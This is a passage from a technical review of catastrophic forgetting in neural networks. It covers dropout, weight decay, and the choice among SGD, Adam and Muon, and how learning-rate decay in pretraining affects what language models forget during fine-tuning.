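The noise made no such difference when Transformer-XL, an early transformer language model, was trained on 103 million tokens. Dropout still cut its perplexity, a measure of prediction error, from 29.5 to 23.4. These results concern generalisation, but they suggest that any protection the noise gives against forgetting may disappear in models trained on plenty of data.

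### Dropout and weight decay tested separately

In *A continual learning survey*, De Lange, Aljundi and colleagues (2019) provide a better test because they added dropout and weight decay separately. They trained four networks on ten tasks from Tiny ImageNet, a collection of small photographs, with 20 categories and 8,000 training images per task. Training lasted up to 70 passes through the data. The dropout probability was 0.5 and the weight decay strength was 0.0001. Each cell gives final average accuracy (%), then forgetting (percentage points), for training with no special protection against forgetting.

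| Network | Neither | Dropout | Weight decay |
|---|---|---|---|
| Small | 16.3 / 34.8 | 19.5 / 32.6 | 15.1 / 34.6 |
| Base | 21.3 / 26.9 | 29.2 / 26.4 | 19.1 / 29.3 |
| Wide | 25.3 / 24.2 | 30.8 / 26.1 | 22.8 / 27.2 |
| Deep | 20.8 / 20.6 | 23.1 / 27.3 | 19.5 / 21.3 |

Dropout raised final accuracy in all four networks but reduced forgetting in only two, and only slightly in the base network. In the deep network it increased forgetting by 6.7 points. Mirzadeh and colleagues cite this survey as showing that networks consistently benefit from dropout, but the benefit was consistent only for accuracy.

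The improvement came mostly from learning new tasks better. If we add forgetting back to final accuracy, dropout appears to have raised accuracy on newly learned tasks by roughly seven to nine points in the three larger networks. These networks overfitted their small training sets, and dropout reduces overfitting. In the MNIST experiments, networks learned new tasks slightly less well with dropout, so it seems to have helped for different reasons in the two settings.

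Dropout can also interfere with methods that protect old weights. With EWC on the base network, dropout raised forgetting from 7.5 to 12.5 points and left accuracy almost unchanged. De Lange and colleagues suggest that redundancy leaves fewer unimportant weights free to learn new tasks. This may partly explain why EWC gained less than plain SGD from the 2020 recipe.

### How to tell the explanations apart

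The three accounts of dropout make different predictions:

| Experiment | Capacity | Gating | Width |
|---|---|---|---|
| Compare networks of the same size | Little or no benefit | Benefit | Benefit |
| Change the weights at random, with no second task | No particular benefit | No particular benefit | Benefit |
| Count the units active on both tasks | No change expected | Fewer with dropout | No change required |

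The survey compared networks of the same size with and without dropout, so the accuracy gains it found with dropout suggest that capacity is not the whole explanation. Its results on forgetting are too mixed to favour either gating or width as an explanation.

A useful experiment would hold the learning rate constant and use dropout on the first task only, the second only, both or neither. If the protection comes mainly from the width of the old minimum, dropout on the first task should provide most of it. The earlier two-by-two experiment had the right layout but changed the other settings at the same time.

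Another test would replace dropout with Wei and colleagues' penalty, which switches no units off. They found that the penalty plus suitable noise could match dropout's performance in language modelling, although the penalty made training about three times slower. If the penalty reduced forgetting as much as dropout does, switching units off could not be essential. Researchers could then silence the units active only on the second task and check whether the network can still do the first. Several of the accounts may be partly right, since a network could have both redundant units and selective ones.

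### Why doesn't weight decay help?

In the Tiny ImageNet experiments, weight decay lowered final accuracy in all four networks and increased forgetting in three. It barely changed how well the networks learned new tasks.

This is a problem for the width account. In the one-unit network, weight decay penalises v² + w², which is exactly half the sharpness at any solution with the correct output. It therefore pushes training towards v = w = 1, the flattest of these solutions, while dropout's penalty is the same for all of them. If flatness were the main reason for dropout's benefit, you would expect weight decay to do at least as well.

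One possible reason weight decay fails is that it shrinks weights the first task relies on, and once that task's data are gone, nothing restores them unless the new task needs them too. But the direct effect is fairly small at ordinary settings. With a learning rate of 0.01 and a decay strength of 0.0001, 10,000 steps of plain SGD shrink an unused weight by about 1%, or roughly 10% with momentum of 0.9.

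Mirzadeh and colleagues also blame an interaction with batch normalisation, which rescales each unit's input to a standard mean and variance across the batch. Doubling all the weights into a unit then leaves its output unchanged. It also halves the gradient, and the resulting step is a quarter as large relative to the weights. The effective learning rate for the weights' direction is therefore

$$\eta_{\text{eff}} = \frac{\eta}{\lVert w\rVert^2}$$

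Without weight decay, the weights keep growing, which lowers the effective learning rate even though the nominal rate η is constant. Weight decay keeps the effective rate higher by limiting this growth. *Norm matters* (2018) found that adjusting the learning rate to compensate could give the same accuracy benefit without weight decay.

Li and Arora (2019), in *An Exponential Learning Rate Schedule for Deep Learning*, proved the stronger result that, for a normalised network trained by SGD without momentum, weight decay of strength λ with a fixed learning rate η has the same effect as no decay with a learning rate that grows by a factor of (1 − λη)⁻² at every step. In one of their experiments with momentum, the equivalent rate grew by 48% per pass through the data.

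From this, Mirzadeh and colleagues infer that weight decay amounts to raising the learning rate and may increase displacement. The conclusion is reasonable, but the exponential growth is misleading because the weights in the equivalent run grow too. Li and Arora found that the ratio ‖w‖²/η stayed constant, so the effective rate did too. The relevant comparison is with a network that has a constant nominal rate and no weight decay, whose effective rate falls even without a schedule. Weight decay prevents that fall, and so removes a form of learning-rate decay that might have protected earlier tasks.

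Normalisation also reverses weight decay's effect on sharpness. In a normalised network, halving the weights leaves the loss unchanged but quadruples its curvature, so weight decay makes the minimum sharper by the usual measure. None of this applies to networks without normalisation, where weight decay must increase forgetting in some other way.

### Weight decay in language models

Weight decay can make a language model better at learning new tasks. In *Weight Decay Improves Language Model Plasticity*, Han, Bordt and colleagues (2026) pretrained models of up to 4 billion weights with different strengths of weight decay, then fine-tuned them on twelve tasks. The usual strength is 0.1. On the reasoning tasks, the best results after fine-tuning came from a strength of 1.0 for models pretrained on 20 tokens per weight, and 0.3 for those pretrained on 140.

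The best value for fine-tuning wasn't always the best for pretraining. For the 1-billion-weight model with the longer pretraining, raising the strength from 0.1 to 0.3 increased validation loss slightly, from 2.609 to 2.621, but improved results after fine-tuning.

Han and colleagues use "plasticity" to mean performance on the new task after fine-tuning. They didn't test whether the models kept their old abilities, so the finding doesn't conflict with the Tiny ImageNet results. Stronger weight decay did reduce the gap between training and validation loss, which suggests that the models retained less about the particular texts they had trained on.

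In *How Much Can We Forget about Data Contamination?*, Bordt, Srinivas and colleagues (2024) provide more direct evidence of forgetting. They inserted benchmark questions into the training data of a language model with 124 million weights, then continued training at four strengths of weight decay, keeping everything else the same. Stronger weight decay made the model forget the questions faster. Their plots of the forgetting cover 62,500 steps at a strength of 0.1, but only 120 at the strongest setting.

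The optimiser they used, AdamW, is a version of Adam that multiplies every weight by 1 − ηλ at each step, separately from the gradient update. After n steps at a constant rate, the direct contribution of an old update has therefore shrunk to

$$(1-\eta\lambda)^n \approx e^{-\eta\lambda n}$$

With weight decay alone, a weight halves in about 23,000 steps at a learning rate of 0.0003 and a decay strength of 0.1, or in about 2,300 steps at a strength of 1.0. The model forgot faster than these rates predict at every strength tested, and it also forgot without weight decay, so later gradient updates must erase much of the information. These experiments tested memory of individual questions, and a model might forget those while keeping its broader abilities.

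Forgetting is useful when old information is no longer true. Ramesh, Lewandowski and Schmidhuber (2026), in *Learning to Forget*, trained a network on a stream of handwritten characters and reassigned all the labels every 2,500 steps. Without weight decay, SGD averaged 25.8% accuracy over the stream. A well-chosen fixed decay on the final layer alone raised this to 80.1%, because it removed outdated labels from that layer without decaying the features in earlier layers.

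Ramesh and colleagues' own method learns a separate decay rate for each weight in the final layer and reached 80.7%. In a simpler problem with 20 inputs, the learned rates were about 0.9 for weights on irrelevant inputs and 0.02 for weights on relevant ones, giving memories of roughly one step and 50 steps. They measured how well the network tracked the current task, not whether it could still do earlier ones. But using the same decay rate for every weight is probably a poor choice when some of what the network has learned is still useful.

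## Does plain SGD forget less than Adam?

Small networks that start from random weights usually forget less with plain SGD than with Adam. But developers pretrain most language models with Adam, and fine-tuning all the weights of those models with Adam tends to preserve more old knowledge than switching to another optimiser. The stable and naive networks in the 2020 experiments by Mirzadeh and colleagues both used SGD, so comparing them can't show whether the choice of optimiser mattered.

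### One gradient, two displacements

SGD moves each weight in proportion to its gradient, whereas Adam moves it by

$$\Delta w = -\eta\,\frac{m}{\sqrt{v}+\epsilon}$$

where m is the running average of the weight's gradient, v is the running average of the gradient's square, and ε is a tiny constant that prevents division by zero. Both averages start at zero, and Adam corrects for this, so on the first step m equals the gradient and √v equals its size. Every weight then moves by η, however large or small its gradient.

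The table below compares SGD and Adam on the earlier two-weight network, whose loss on the old task has curvatures of 200 and 2. The learning rates are 0.1 for SGD and 0.07 for Adam, so both move the weights about the same distance.

| New task's gradient | Optimiser | Displacement | Rise in old task's loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| (0.1, 1) | SGD | (−0.01, −0.10) | 0.02 |
| (0.1, 1) | Adam | (−0.07, −0.07) | 0.49 |
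| (1, 0.1) | SGD | (−0.10, −0.01) | 1.00 |
| (1, 0.1) | Adam | (−0.07, −0.07) | 0.49 |

If the new task's large gradient falls on the gently curved weight, Adam forgets about 25 times as much as SGD, because it moves both weights equally far. If the large gradient falls on the steep weight, Adam forgets half as much as SGD. Peng and colleagues found that a new task's updates tend to line up with the old task's steep directions. This resembles the second case and, if anything, favours Adam. But the steep directions of a real network rarely coincide with single weights, so we can't use the example to predict which optimiser will forget less.

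The first case seems to arise in language models. A model has a vector of output weights for each token in its vocabulary. Tokens that never appear in the new data still receive small gradients, because training lowers their probability in favour of the correct token. Adam can turn these small gradients into large steps. *A Deafening Silence* (2026) traces forgetting after a change of subject matter to the output vectors of these tokens.

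### Adam's averages when the task changes

At Adam's usual settings, m keeps 90% of its old value at each step and v keeps 99.9%. Half of the old m is gone after about seven steps, but half of the old v remains after about 690. Unless someone resets the averages, Adam therefore starts a new task with an estimate of gradient size from the previous task.

Suppose a network has learned the old task, and the gradient on one weight fluctuates around zero with a typical size of 0.01. Adam's running average of the gradient, m, is then about 0, and its running average of the squared gradient, v, is about 0.0001. If the new task produces a steady gradient of 1, the first step is 3.0 times the learning rate, the fifth is 5.7 times and the twelfth is 6.5 times. After 700 steps, each step is still 1.4 times the learning rate. If both averages were reset when the task changed, every step would equal the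 learning rate. Adam may therefore take its largest steps just after training on the old data ends.

Adam can also protect some weights early in the new task. A weight with large, noisy gradients at the end of the old task has a large v, Adam's running average of squared gradients, so its steps on the new task are small for the first few hundred updates. Plain SGD stores no gradient history, and SGD with momentum stores only an average of the gradient, so neither shrinks steps in this way.

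*Hidden Failure Modes of Gradient Modification under Adam in Continual Learning* (2026) reports that protecting the stored averages as well as the weights reduced forgetting by 0.9 to 1.1 points for SGD with momentum and by 1.5 to 1.9 points for Adam. The paper calls this comparison suggestive rather than conclusive because the two optimisers differ in more than their stored averages.

### Four optimisers on four testbeds

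Ashley and colleagues compared SGD, SGD with momentum, RMSProp and Adam. They matched the settings of SGD with momentum and RMSProp to Adam's to see whether one of Adam's two components was responsible for its forgetting. For each optimiser and testbed, they chose the learning rate that gave the best learning, then ran the optimiser at that rate with 500 new random seeds.

- **MNIST:** a network learns to recognise ones and twos, then threes and fours, then repeats both tasks. Each phase ends once the running accuracy has stayed at 90% for five steps.
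- **Fashion MNIST:** the same procedure, with four types of clothing.
- **Mountain Car:** an underpowered car rocks back and forth to climb out of a valley.
- **Acrobot:** a two-part pendulum swings until its tip rises above a line.

Mountain Car and Acrobot are standard reinforcement-learning problems, but here a fixed rule chose the actions. The car, for example, always accelerated in the direction it was already moving. The network only had to estimate the value of each state, which in these problems means predicting how many steps remain.

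The researchers used four metrics. Retention is the accuracy on the first task just after the network masters the second. Relearning is the number of steps the network first needed to master a task, divided by the number it needed the second time. Activation overlap measures how far two examples, a and b, activate the same hidden units:

$$s(a,b) = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} h_i(a)\,h_i(b)$$

where hᵢ(a) is the activation of unit i on example a, and n is the number of units. Pairwise interference is the change in the error on example a after one update on example b. If the error on a rises from 0.50 to 0.53, the interference is 0.03. A negative value means that learning b helped with a.

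Retention and relearning require separate tasks, so they apply only to the image testbeds. The table below gives the rankings, with 1 for the least forgetting and "=" for a tie.

| Metric | Testbed | SGD | Momentum | RMSProp | Adam |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Retention | MNIST | 2 | =3 | 1 | =3 |
| Relearning | MNIST | 1 | 3 | 2 | 4 |
| Relearning | Fashion MNIST | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 |
| Activation overlap | MNIST | =1 | =1 | 3 | 4 |
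| Activation overlap | Fashion MNIST | =1 | =1 | =3 | =3 |
| Activation overlap | Mountain Car | 3 | 1 | 2 | 4 |
| Activation overlap | Acrobot | 2 | 4 | 1 | 3 |
| Pairwise interference | MNIST | 1 | =3 | 2 | =3 |
| Pairwise interference | Fashion MNIST | =1 | =3 | =1 | =3 |
| Pairwise interference | Mountain Car | 4 | =1 | 3 | =1 |
| Pairwise interference | Acrobot | 2 | 1 | =3 | =3 |

SGD came first or second in nine of the 11 rankings, momentum and RMSProp in six each, and Adam in one. Retention on Fashion MNIST was below 0.1% with every optimiser, too low to rank them. Ashley and colleagues recommend using SGD without momentum when in doubt and avoiding Adam where forgetting is likely.

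### How strong is the case against Adam?

The relearning results look worst for Adam. These are the average numbers of steps needed to master the first task:

| | MNIST, first time | MNIST, second time | Fashion MNIST, first time | Fashion MNIST, second time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SGD | 106 | 52 | 58 | 76 |
| Momentum | 136 | 155 | 107 | 205 |
| RMSProp | 60 | 49 | 36 | 81 |
| Adam | 83 | 136 | 60 | 153 |

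On MNIST, SGD relearned the task in half the time it had first needed, while Adam took longer than it had from random weights. RMSProp relearned the task slightly faster than SGD, but it ranks lower because the ranking compares relearning time with initial learning time, and RMSProp had also learned the task quickly the first time.

RMSProp had by far the best MNIST retention, which suggests that scaling each weight's step isn't what causes Adam's forgetting. Momentum is a more likely cause. Raising it from 0.9 to 0.99 increased the time needed to relearn MNIST from 155 steps to 806. However, this change also makes each step up to ten times larger unless the learning rate is lowered to compensate, so step size may explain part of the effect.

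The length of training on the second task also differed, because it continued until the network mastered the task. On MNIST this took 100 steps with RMSProp, 121 with SGD, 162 with Adam and 192 with momentum. The two optimisers with the best retention, RMSProp and SGD, also ran for the fewest steps, which left less opportunity to overwrite the first task.

SGD's advantage mostly disappeared in the value-estimation testbeds. On Mountain Car, it had the worst interference of the four optimisers, while Adam tied for the best. Low interference also didn't mean good predictions. On Acrobot, RMSProp was clearly the most accurate, and Adam overtook SGD after about 250 episodes. These testbeds don't involve control, in which an agent chooses its own actions and so changes the data it learns from. A comparison of SGD and Adam in the card game Hanabi, discussed later, is more relevant to control.

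*Optimizers Qualitatively Alter Solutions And We Should Leverage This* (2025) offers more evidence against Adam in small networks. A two-layer network was trained on successive pairs of MNIST digits, with one pass through the data for each pair. Accuracy on earlier pairs fell much more sharply with Adam than with Shampoo, an optimiser that rescales whole weight matrices instead of single weights. Lowering Adam's learning rate didn't reduce the forgetting.

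Comparing optimisers after the same number of steps can also make SGD look better than it is. In the language-model experiments of *Spurious Forgetting in Continual Learning of Language Models* (2025), forgetting appeared with SGD after about 3,000 steps at a learning rate of 0.0001 and after 6,000 steps at half that rate. With AdamW, it appeared within 200 to 1,000 steps, at much lower learning rates. SGD also learned much more slowly, so a short experiment might have found no forgetting because the model had hardly learned anything.

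### Fine-tuning with the pretraining optimiser

Ashley and colleagues used the same optimiser for the old and new tasks, but with a pretrained language model, someone else has usually chosen the first optimiser. The choice now often includes Muon, which several developers have used to pretrain large models. Muon makes the singular values of a layer's update matrix roughly equal. These values measure the update's strength in separate directions, so a direction with a weak gradient changes about as much as one with a strong gradient. Muon handles only weight matrices, and developers usually keep Adam for the embeddings and output layer, so the problem with neglected tokens probably affects both optimisers.

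Liu, Wang and Zhang (May 2026) reported in *Optimizer-Model Consistency* that full fine-tuning forgets less when it uses the same optimiser as pretraining. They pretrained two versions of GPT-2-small (about 123 million weights) on 8 billion tokens of web text, one with AdamW and the other with Muon. They then fine-tuned each on mathematics, instruction following or code, using several learning rates and saving the model at several points. They plotted the learning-forgetting frontier from all these runs, measuring forgetting by the loss on web text.

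On all three tasks, whichever optimiser had pretrained the model, AdamW or Muon, had the better frontier. This is good evidence that the old model matters, because an optimiser that simply forgot less would have had the better frontier for both models. AdamW also had the best frontier when Llama-2-7B, which was pretrained with AdamW, was fine-tuned on mathematics. No Muon-pretrained model of that size was available for the reverse test.

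SGD could learn the new tasks, but it forgot significantly more than the other optimisers at the same level of learning. However, Liu and colleagues didn't use plain SGD; they added momentum and rescaled each layer's update to a fixed size. They also didn't pretrain a model with SGD, so its poor result could be another case of mismatch with the pretraining optimiser.

Qu, Huang and Horvath (2026) found a similar penalty for switching optimisers in *Can Muon Fine-tune Adam-Pretrained Models?* They fine-tuned Llama-2-7B on mathematics and tested it on common-sense questions, where the original model averaged 63.5%. Some of their runs used LoRA, which freezes the original weights and adds a small trainable correction to each chosen weight matrix.

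| Fine-tuning method | Mathematics | Common sense |
|---|---|---|
| Adam, all weights | 61.7% | 56.8% |
| Muon, all weights | 57.4% | 55.4% |
| Adam, LoRA | 59.6% | 57.7% |
| Muon, LoRA | 59.6% | 56.9% |

With full fine-tuning, Muon learned less mathematics and forgot more, so better learning doesn't explain its extra forgetting. LoRA removed Muon's disadvantage on mathematics and about halved its disadvantage on common sense.

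### Is LoRA better than choosing the right optimiser?

Liu and colleagues argue that the common view that LoRA learns less but forgets less, which the table above seems to support, comes from testing each method only at the learning rate that is best for the new task. They reproduced the usual result that way, but full fine-tuning also forgot less when they lowered its learning rate. In the GPT-2 experiments, every LoRA model had a fully fine-tuned counterpart that forgot less and learned at least as much.

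The argument is convincing for people who can run full fine-tuning and are willing to try several learning rates, though LoRA still needs far less memory. Among the LoRA runs, larger corrections generally gave a better tradeoff. If LoRA protected old knowledge mainly by restricting the update, you would expect smaller corrections to do better.

### Why might the same optimiser forget less?

The explanation in *Optimizer-Model Consistency* starts from the second-order formula for forgetting. For one layer, Liu and colleagues simplify it to

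$$F \propto \tfrac{1}{2}\,\mathbb{E}\,\lVert \Delta W\,x\rVert^2$$

where ΔW is the change in the layer's weight matrix and x is the layer's input when the model reads pretraining text. On this view, a change to the weights causes forgetting only if it changes the layer's output on old text.

They treat an optimiser as choosing the step that reduces the loss most within a size limit. An idealised Adam limits the largest change to any single weight, while Muon limits how much the update can change a layer's output for an input of length 1. They argue that pretraining with Adam therefore favours sparse inputs, with a few large entries, while Muon permits dense ones, with many moderate entries. Consistent with this, they found much sparser activations in models trained with AdamW than in those trained with Muon, especially in the inputs to each layer.

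Consider a layer with two inputs and one output. Suppose that changing its weights by (a, b) lowers the new task's loss by 3a + b. To lower it by 1, the idealised Adam changes the weights by (0.25, 0.25). With only one output, Muon follows the gradient and changes them by (0.3, 0.1). The layer's output on old text then changes as follows:

| Old input | Change with Adam | Change with Muon |
|---|---|---|
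| Sparse, (1, 0) | 0.25 | 0.30 |
| Dense, (0.71, 0.71) | 0.35 | 0.28 |
| Sparse, (0, 1) | 0.25 | 0.10 |

The first two rows match the theory, since Adam disturbs the sparse input less and Muon disturbs the dense one less. The third row doesn't match, because Muon puts most of its change on a weight that the old input doesn't use.

Liu and colleagues exclude cases like the third by assuming that the update and the old inputs are about as closely aligned as the size limit allows. Under this and several other assumptions, they prove that, among the optimisers they consider, matching the pretraining optimiser gives close to the least forgetting possible for a given amount of learning. The proof ignores constant factors and treats the new task's loss as linear. It also doesn't cover SGD, because SGD's limit on the overall length of the update falls outside their family of size limits. The theory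 plausibly explains why the ranking of AdamW and Muon reverses, but the reversed frontiers are much stronger evidence than the proof.

### Forgetting at equal fine-tuning loss

Muon looks considerably worse in an October 2026 study, *Sharpness-Aware Orthogonalized Momentum Algorithms*. Geetika, Chauhan and colleagues took two released models, a 124-million-weight GPT-2 (which they call nanoGPT) and the smaller Pythia-70M, and continued pretraining them on educational web text. They then fine-tuned the models for 64 steps on code, mathematics, chat or text about music, and compared the optimisers at the same fine-tuning loss. The table gives the loss on the web text before and after fine-tuning, with the second figure averaged over the four fine-tuning datasets.

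| | nanoGPT, before | nanoGPT, after | Rise | Pythia-70M, before | Pythia-70M, after | Rise |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AdamW | 3.142 | 3.304 | 0.162 | 3.528 | 3.811 | 0.283 |
| Muon | 3.144 | 3.409 | 0.265 | 3.515 | 4.111 | 0.596 |
| SGD | 3.185 | 3.310 | 0.125 | 3.631 | 3.783 | 0.152 |

Muon forgot about 1.6 times as much as AdamW on nanoGPT and 2.1 times as much on Pythia-70M. Geetika and colleagues attribute part of this gap to a mismatch between the optimiser used for pretraining and the one used afterwards, because they describe every run as starting from one AdamW-pretrained model. But the starting losses differ, and the captions describe models pretrained with each optimiser, so the table probably compares models trained with AdamW throughout to models trained with Muon throughout.

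If so, using the same optimiser twice didn't protect the Muon models. This is only weak evidence against optimiser-model consistency, because the extra pretraining covered about 0.4 billion tokens and the released weights almost certainly came from Adam or a similar optimiser. So even the Muon models had probably learned mostly with a different optimiser.

SGD forgot the least, but the researchers exclude it from the comparison because its models started with a clearly higher loss. That is a good reason to distrust the rise in loss, but the final loss is still informative. At the same fine-tuning loss, SGD's final loss was almost the same as AdamW's on nanoGPT and slightly lower on Pythia-70M. This is hard to reconcile with SGD's poor frontier in the experiments by Liu and colleagues. They rescaled the updates and fine-tuned for longer (800 to 6,100 steps on GPT-2), which may explain the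 difference, but neither study tests this.

Geetika and colleagues also combined Muon with variants of SAM, an optimiser designed to find flat minima. The best variant reduced Muon's forgetting by 16% on nanoGPT, with most of the reduction on code, but no variant changed it by more than about 1% on Pythia-70M. Muon still forgot more than AdamW with every variant.

### Does any optimiser forget less in itself?

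A comparison of how much optimisers forget should use each one to train the model on both the old task and the new one. SGD did best in most of the tests that Ashley and colleagues ran this way. When Liu and colleagues used either Muon or AdamW throughout, Muon gave a much better trade-off between learning and forgetting on instruction following, a slightly better one on code and a slightly worse one on mathematics. They suspect that models trained with Muon memorise examples before fully learning the general patterns. In a separate test on text with half the passages scrambled, the model trained with Muon reproduced more of the scrambled passages and less of the intact ones than the model trained with AdamW.

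Muon did better still in an experiment with a longer series of tasks. Sincari, Gheorghe and Barbalau (2026), in *Muon Can Outperform Dedicated Continual Learning Methods*, used LoRA to train the language model T5-Large on four text-classification tasks in sequence. Accuracy just after learning each task averaged 83.1% with AdamW and 83.3% with Muon. By the end, accuracy on the earlier tasks had fallen by 9.7 points with AdamW but only 2.7 with Muon. Muon's updates were about as large as AdamW's but spread over 7.0 effective directions instead of 1.4. Both optimisers had the same learning rate, so AdamW might do better with its own tuning. On a more varied set of eight tasks, forgetting was below one point with either optimiser.

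Liu, Yin and colleagues (*When Muon Meets Task Interference*, 2026) also found that replacing AdamW with Muon improved continual learning on CLIP, a family of pretrained image models. They explain this with a bound on how much an update can change the model's output on another task. The bound is lower when no single direction dominates the update. In one model, the strongest 10% of directions accounted for 63.5% of the estimated interference with AdamW and 29.0% with Muon.

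T5 and CLIP were both pretrained with Adam-type optimisers, so these results may conflict with optimiser-model consistency. However, the T5 experiment measured only how much the model forgot of earlier fine-tuning tasks, which it had learned with the same optimiser as the later ones, and not how much it forgot from pretraining. Muon could therefore preserve what the model had recently learned with Muon while damaging older knowledge learned with Adam.

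No optimiser causes the least forgetting in every setting, even when the model was trained with it from the start. For full fine-tuning of a released model, the best default is the optimiser used in pretraining, but the evidence comes mostly from small models and from comparisons between AdamW and Muon. A direct test of plain SGD would require a language model that was also pretrained with SGD.

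## Why can learning-rate decay in pretraining make a language model forget more?

Lowering the learning rate at the end of pretraining gives a better language model, but it probably also leaves the weights in a sharper minimum, where later training causes more forgetting. Lowering the rate between tasks, however, as in the 2020 recipe, reduces forgetting of earlier tasks. The second-order argument can explain both effects, but much of the evidence that decay causes the sharpening is indirect.

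Pretraining produces a base model, which can continue a text but isn't yet very useful as an assistant. Supervised fine-tuning then trains it on example answers, for instance to teach it to follow instructions. If we treat pretraining as the first task and fine-tuning as the second, forgetting is the loss of the base model's abilities during fine-tuning.

Warmup-stable-decay, a newer alternative to the cosine schedule, raises the learning rate to its peak, holds it there, and lowers it only near the end. In a run of 80,000 steps, the rate might reach its peak at step 1,000, stay constant until about step 60,000, and then fall linearly to zero. Because the decay begins at a known point, its effect is easier to study.

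### Catastrophic overtraining

In *Overtrained Language Models Are Harder to Fine-Tune*, Springer, Goyal and colleagues (2025) found cases where a better base model made a worse fine-tuned model, which they call catastrophic overtraining. They took copies of OLMo-1B, an open model with about a billion weights, from different points in its pretraining and fine-tuned each on Anthropic-HH, a set of assistant conversations.

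The base model improved steadily with more pretraining. But after fine-tuning, the copy pretrained on 3 trillion tokens did worse than the copy pretrained on 2.3 trillion. It scored up to 3% lower on AlpacaEval, a test of instruction following, and about 2% lower on ARC, a set of science questions. Overall, it was no better than a copy pretrained on half as many tokens (1.5 trillion). The researchers fine-tuned each copy with the learning rate that worked best on the fine-tuning task.

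These effects are fairly small, and they didn't appear everywhere. When OLMo-1B was fine-tuned to answer questions about images, it scored better on the new task the longer it had been pretrained, though some of its older abilities got worse. OLMo-2-7B showed no overtraining at up to 3 trillion tokens. That is about 430 tokens per weight, compared with 3,000 for OLMo-1B, so the larger model may not have trained for long enough.

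The OLMo-1B checkpoints came from a single run with a falling learning rate, so the later ones had both seen more tokens and trained at lower rates. To separate these two effects, Springer and colleagues pretrained models of 15 to 90 million parameters from scratch on 4 to 128 billion tokens, lowering the learning rate to zero in every run. They then either added random noise to the weights or fine-tuned the models. At the same noise level or fine-tuning learning rate, models pretrained on more tokens lost more of their ability to predict the pretraining text.

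Even with the fine-tuning learning rate that worked best for each new task, the models with 30 million weights eventually got worse at predicting the original text when fine-tuned on four of the six datasets.

### Can more tokens make a model fragile without decay?

Springer and colleagues also give a theoretical reason why long pretraining could be enough by itself. They analyse a two-layer linear network that learns the features of its task one at a time, starting with the strongest. Suppose we add noise of variance γ² to every weight, and the network has d inputs and d outputs. In the idealised case, learning a feature of strength σ changes the loss of the noisy network by

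$$2d\gamma^2\sigma - \sigma^2$$

The σ² term is the improvement from learning the feature. The other term is the extra damage from noise, which can now disrupt the learned feature. If 2dγ² is 0.5, learning a strong feature with σ = 2 lowers the noisy network's loss by 3, but learning a weak one with σ = 0.2 raises it by 0.06. Past a certain point, further training still lowers the network's loss without noise but raises its loss with noise.

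This argument doesn't involve a learning-rate schedule. The experiments with small models are harder to interpret, because models with more pretraining also had much more time to sharpen at low learning rates. All the models followed a cosine schedule that ended at zero, and such a schedule spends about a fifth of its length below 10% of the peak rate. That is 0.8 billion tokens in the shortest run and 26 billion in the longest.

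### Higher fine-tuning rates cause more forgetting at the same loss

Rofin, Varre and Flammarion (2026), in *(How) Learning Rates Regulate Catastrophic Overtraining*, argue that learning-rate decay, rather than the number of tokens alone, drives overtraining. They first fine-tuned four models of about a billion weights each (OLMo 1, OLMo 2, Hubble and Gemma 3) on Anthropic-HH at various constant learning rates, and tracked their average accuracy on six multiple-choice tests of general ability.

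A model fine-tuned at a low learning rate might forget less only because it has learned less. The researchers therefore compared the models at equal loss on the fine-tuning data. In all four, higher rates still weakened general abilities more. On a second dataset, Tülu 3, the models forgot mostly early on and then changed little.

Rofin and colleagues say that the size of the weight changes can't trivially explain the gap, since the models had reached the same loss. This argument isn't very convincing, because two models can fit the new data equally well and lie at very different distances from the base model. Larger weight changes may therefore be part of the explanation.

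They measured what changed inside the models with a quantity they call the mean principal angle. They gave the base model and the fine-tuned model the same text, recorded the activations at one layer, and found the k directions in which each model's activations varied most. The feature drift is then

$$\text{drift} = \frac{1}{k}\sum_{i=1}^{k}\arccos(\sigma_i)$$

where the σᵢ measure how well the two sets of directions line up, from 1 for a perfect match to 0 for perpendicular directions. For example, if k = 1 and the main direction turns from (1, 0) to (0.8, 0.6), σ is 0.8 and the drift is 0.64 radians, or about 37 degrees.

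At equal fine-tuning loss, drift was larger at higher learning rates. The researchers checked their measure of drift on Gemma 3 against a second one based on sparse autoencoders, which break a model's activations into more interpretable features, and the two were almost perfectly correlated.

### Why does drift grow faster than loss falls?

To explain the drift, Rofin and colleagues measured the loss and the drift at points along each of the first 100 fine-tuning steps. Drift grew roughly in proportion to the distance moved. The loss fell quickly at first and then more slowly, and a long enough step overshot its lowest point.

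A parabola makes this easier to see. Suppose the fine-tuning loss has slope g and curvature h along the step. At a learning rate of η the step has length ηg, so it lowers the loss by

$$\eta g^2 - \tfrac{1}{2}h(\eta g)^2 = \eta g^2\left(1 - \tfrac{1}{2}\eta h\right)$$

If the drift is c times the length of the step, the drift for each unit of loss reduction is

$$\frac{c\,\eta g}{\eta g^2\left(1-\tfrac{1}{2}\eta h\right)} = \frac{c}{g\left(1-\tfrac{1}{2}\eta h\right)}$$

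| ηh | Drift per unit of loss reduction, compared with a tiny step |
|---|---|
| 0.2 | 1.1 times |
| 1.0 | 2 times |
| 1.8 | 10 times |

As ηh approaches 2, the limit for stable training, the step still causes drift but hardly lowers the loss. The rate η and the curvature h appear only as a product, so doubling the curvature has the same effect as doubling the rate. In experiments with a fixed fine-tuning rate, starting from later, sharper checkpoints of the base model made each step overshoot more and cause more drift, as a higher rate did.

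This calculation covers a single step, and the drift from successive steps could partly cancel out. But the models fine-tuned at higher learning rates drifted more overall, and most of the difference arose early in training.

### The diagonal network

Rofin and colleagues reproduced the effect in a model simple enough to analyse, a diagonal linear network with 100 inputs. The network multiplies each input by a weight that is the product of two trainable numbers, u and v. About twenty inputs mattered only for the new task, about twenty only for the old one, and about twenty for both. There were fewer training examples than inputs, so the network could fit the new data perfectly in many ways, including some that kept much of the old solution.

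The network started from the weights it had learned on the old task and was trained with SGD until its loss on the new task was near zero. It stayed close to those weights when the steps were small, but with large steps it lost much of the weight on inputs that only the old task needed.

A little algebra suggests why. If g is the gradient with respect to the product uv, one step changes u to u − ηgv and v to v − ηgu, which gives

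$$u^2 - v^2 \;\leftarrow\; (1-\eta^2g^2)\,(u^2-v^2)$$

Very small steps leave u² − v² almost unchanged, so the starting point still influences the network throughout training, whereas large steps remove this influence. One step with ηg = 0.1 removes 1% of the difference, while ten steps with ηg = 0.01 remove only 0.1%, although the total movement is about the same. This fits earlier theory that Rofin and colleagues cite, in which large steps weaken the influence of the initial weights.

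In a comparison of two runs with the same learning rate but different initial sharpness, the run that spent more time in sharp regions forgot more.

### Sharpness rises when the rate falls

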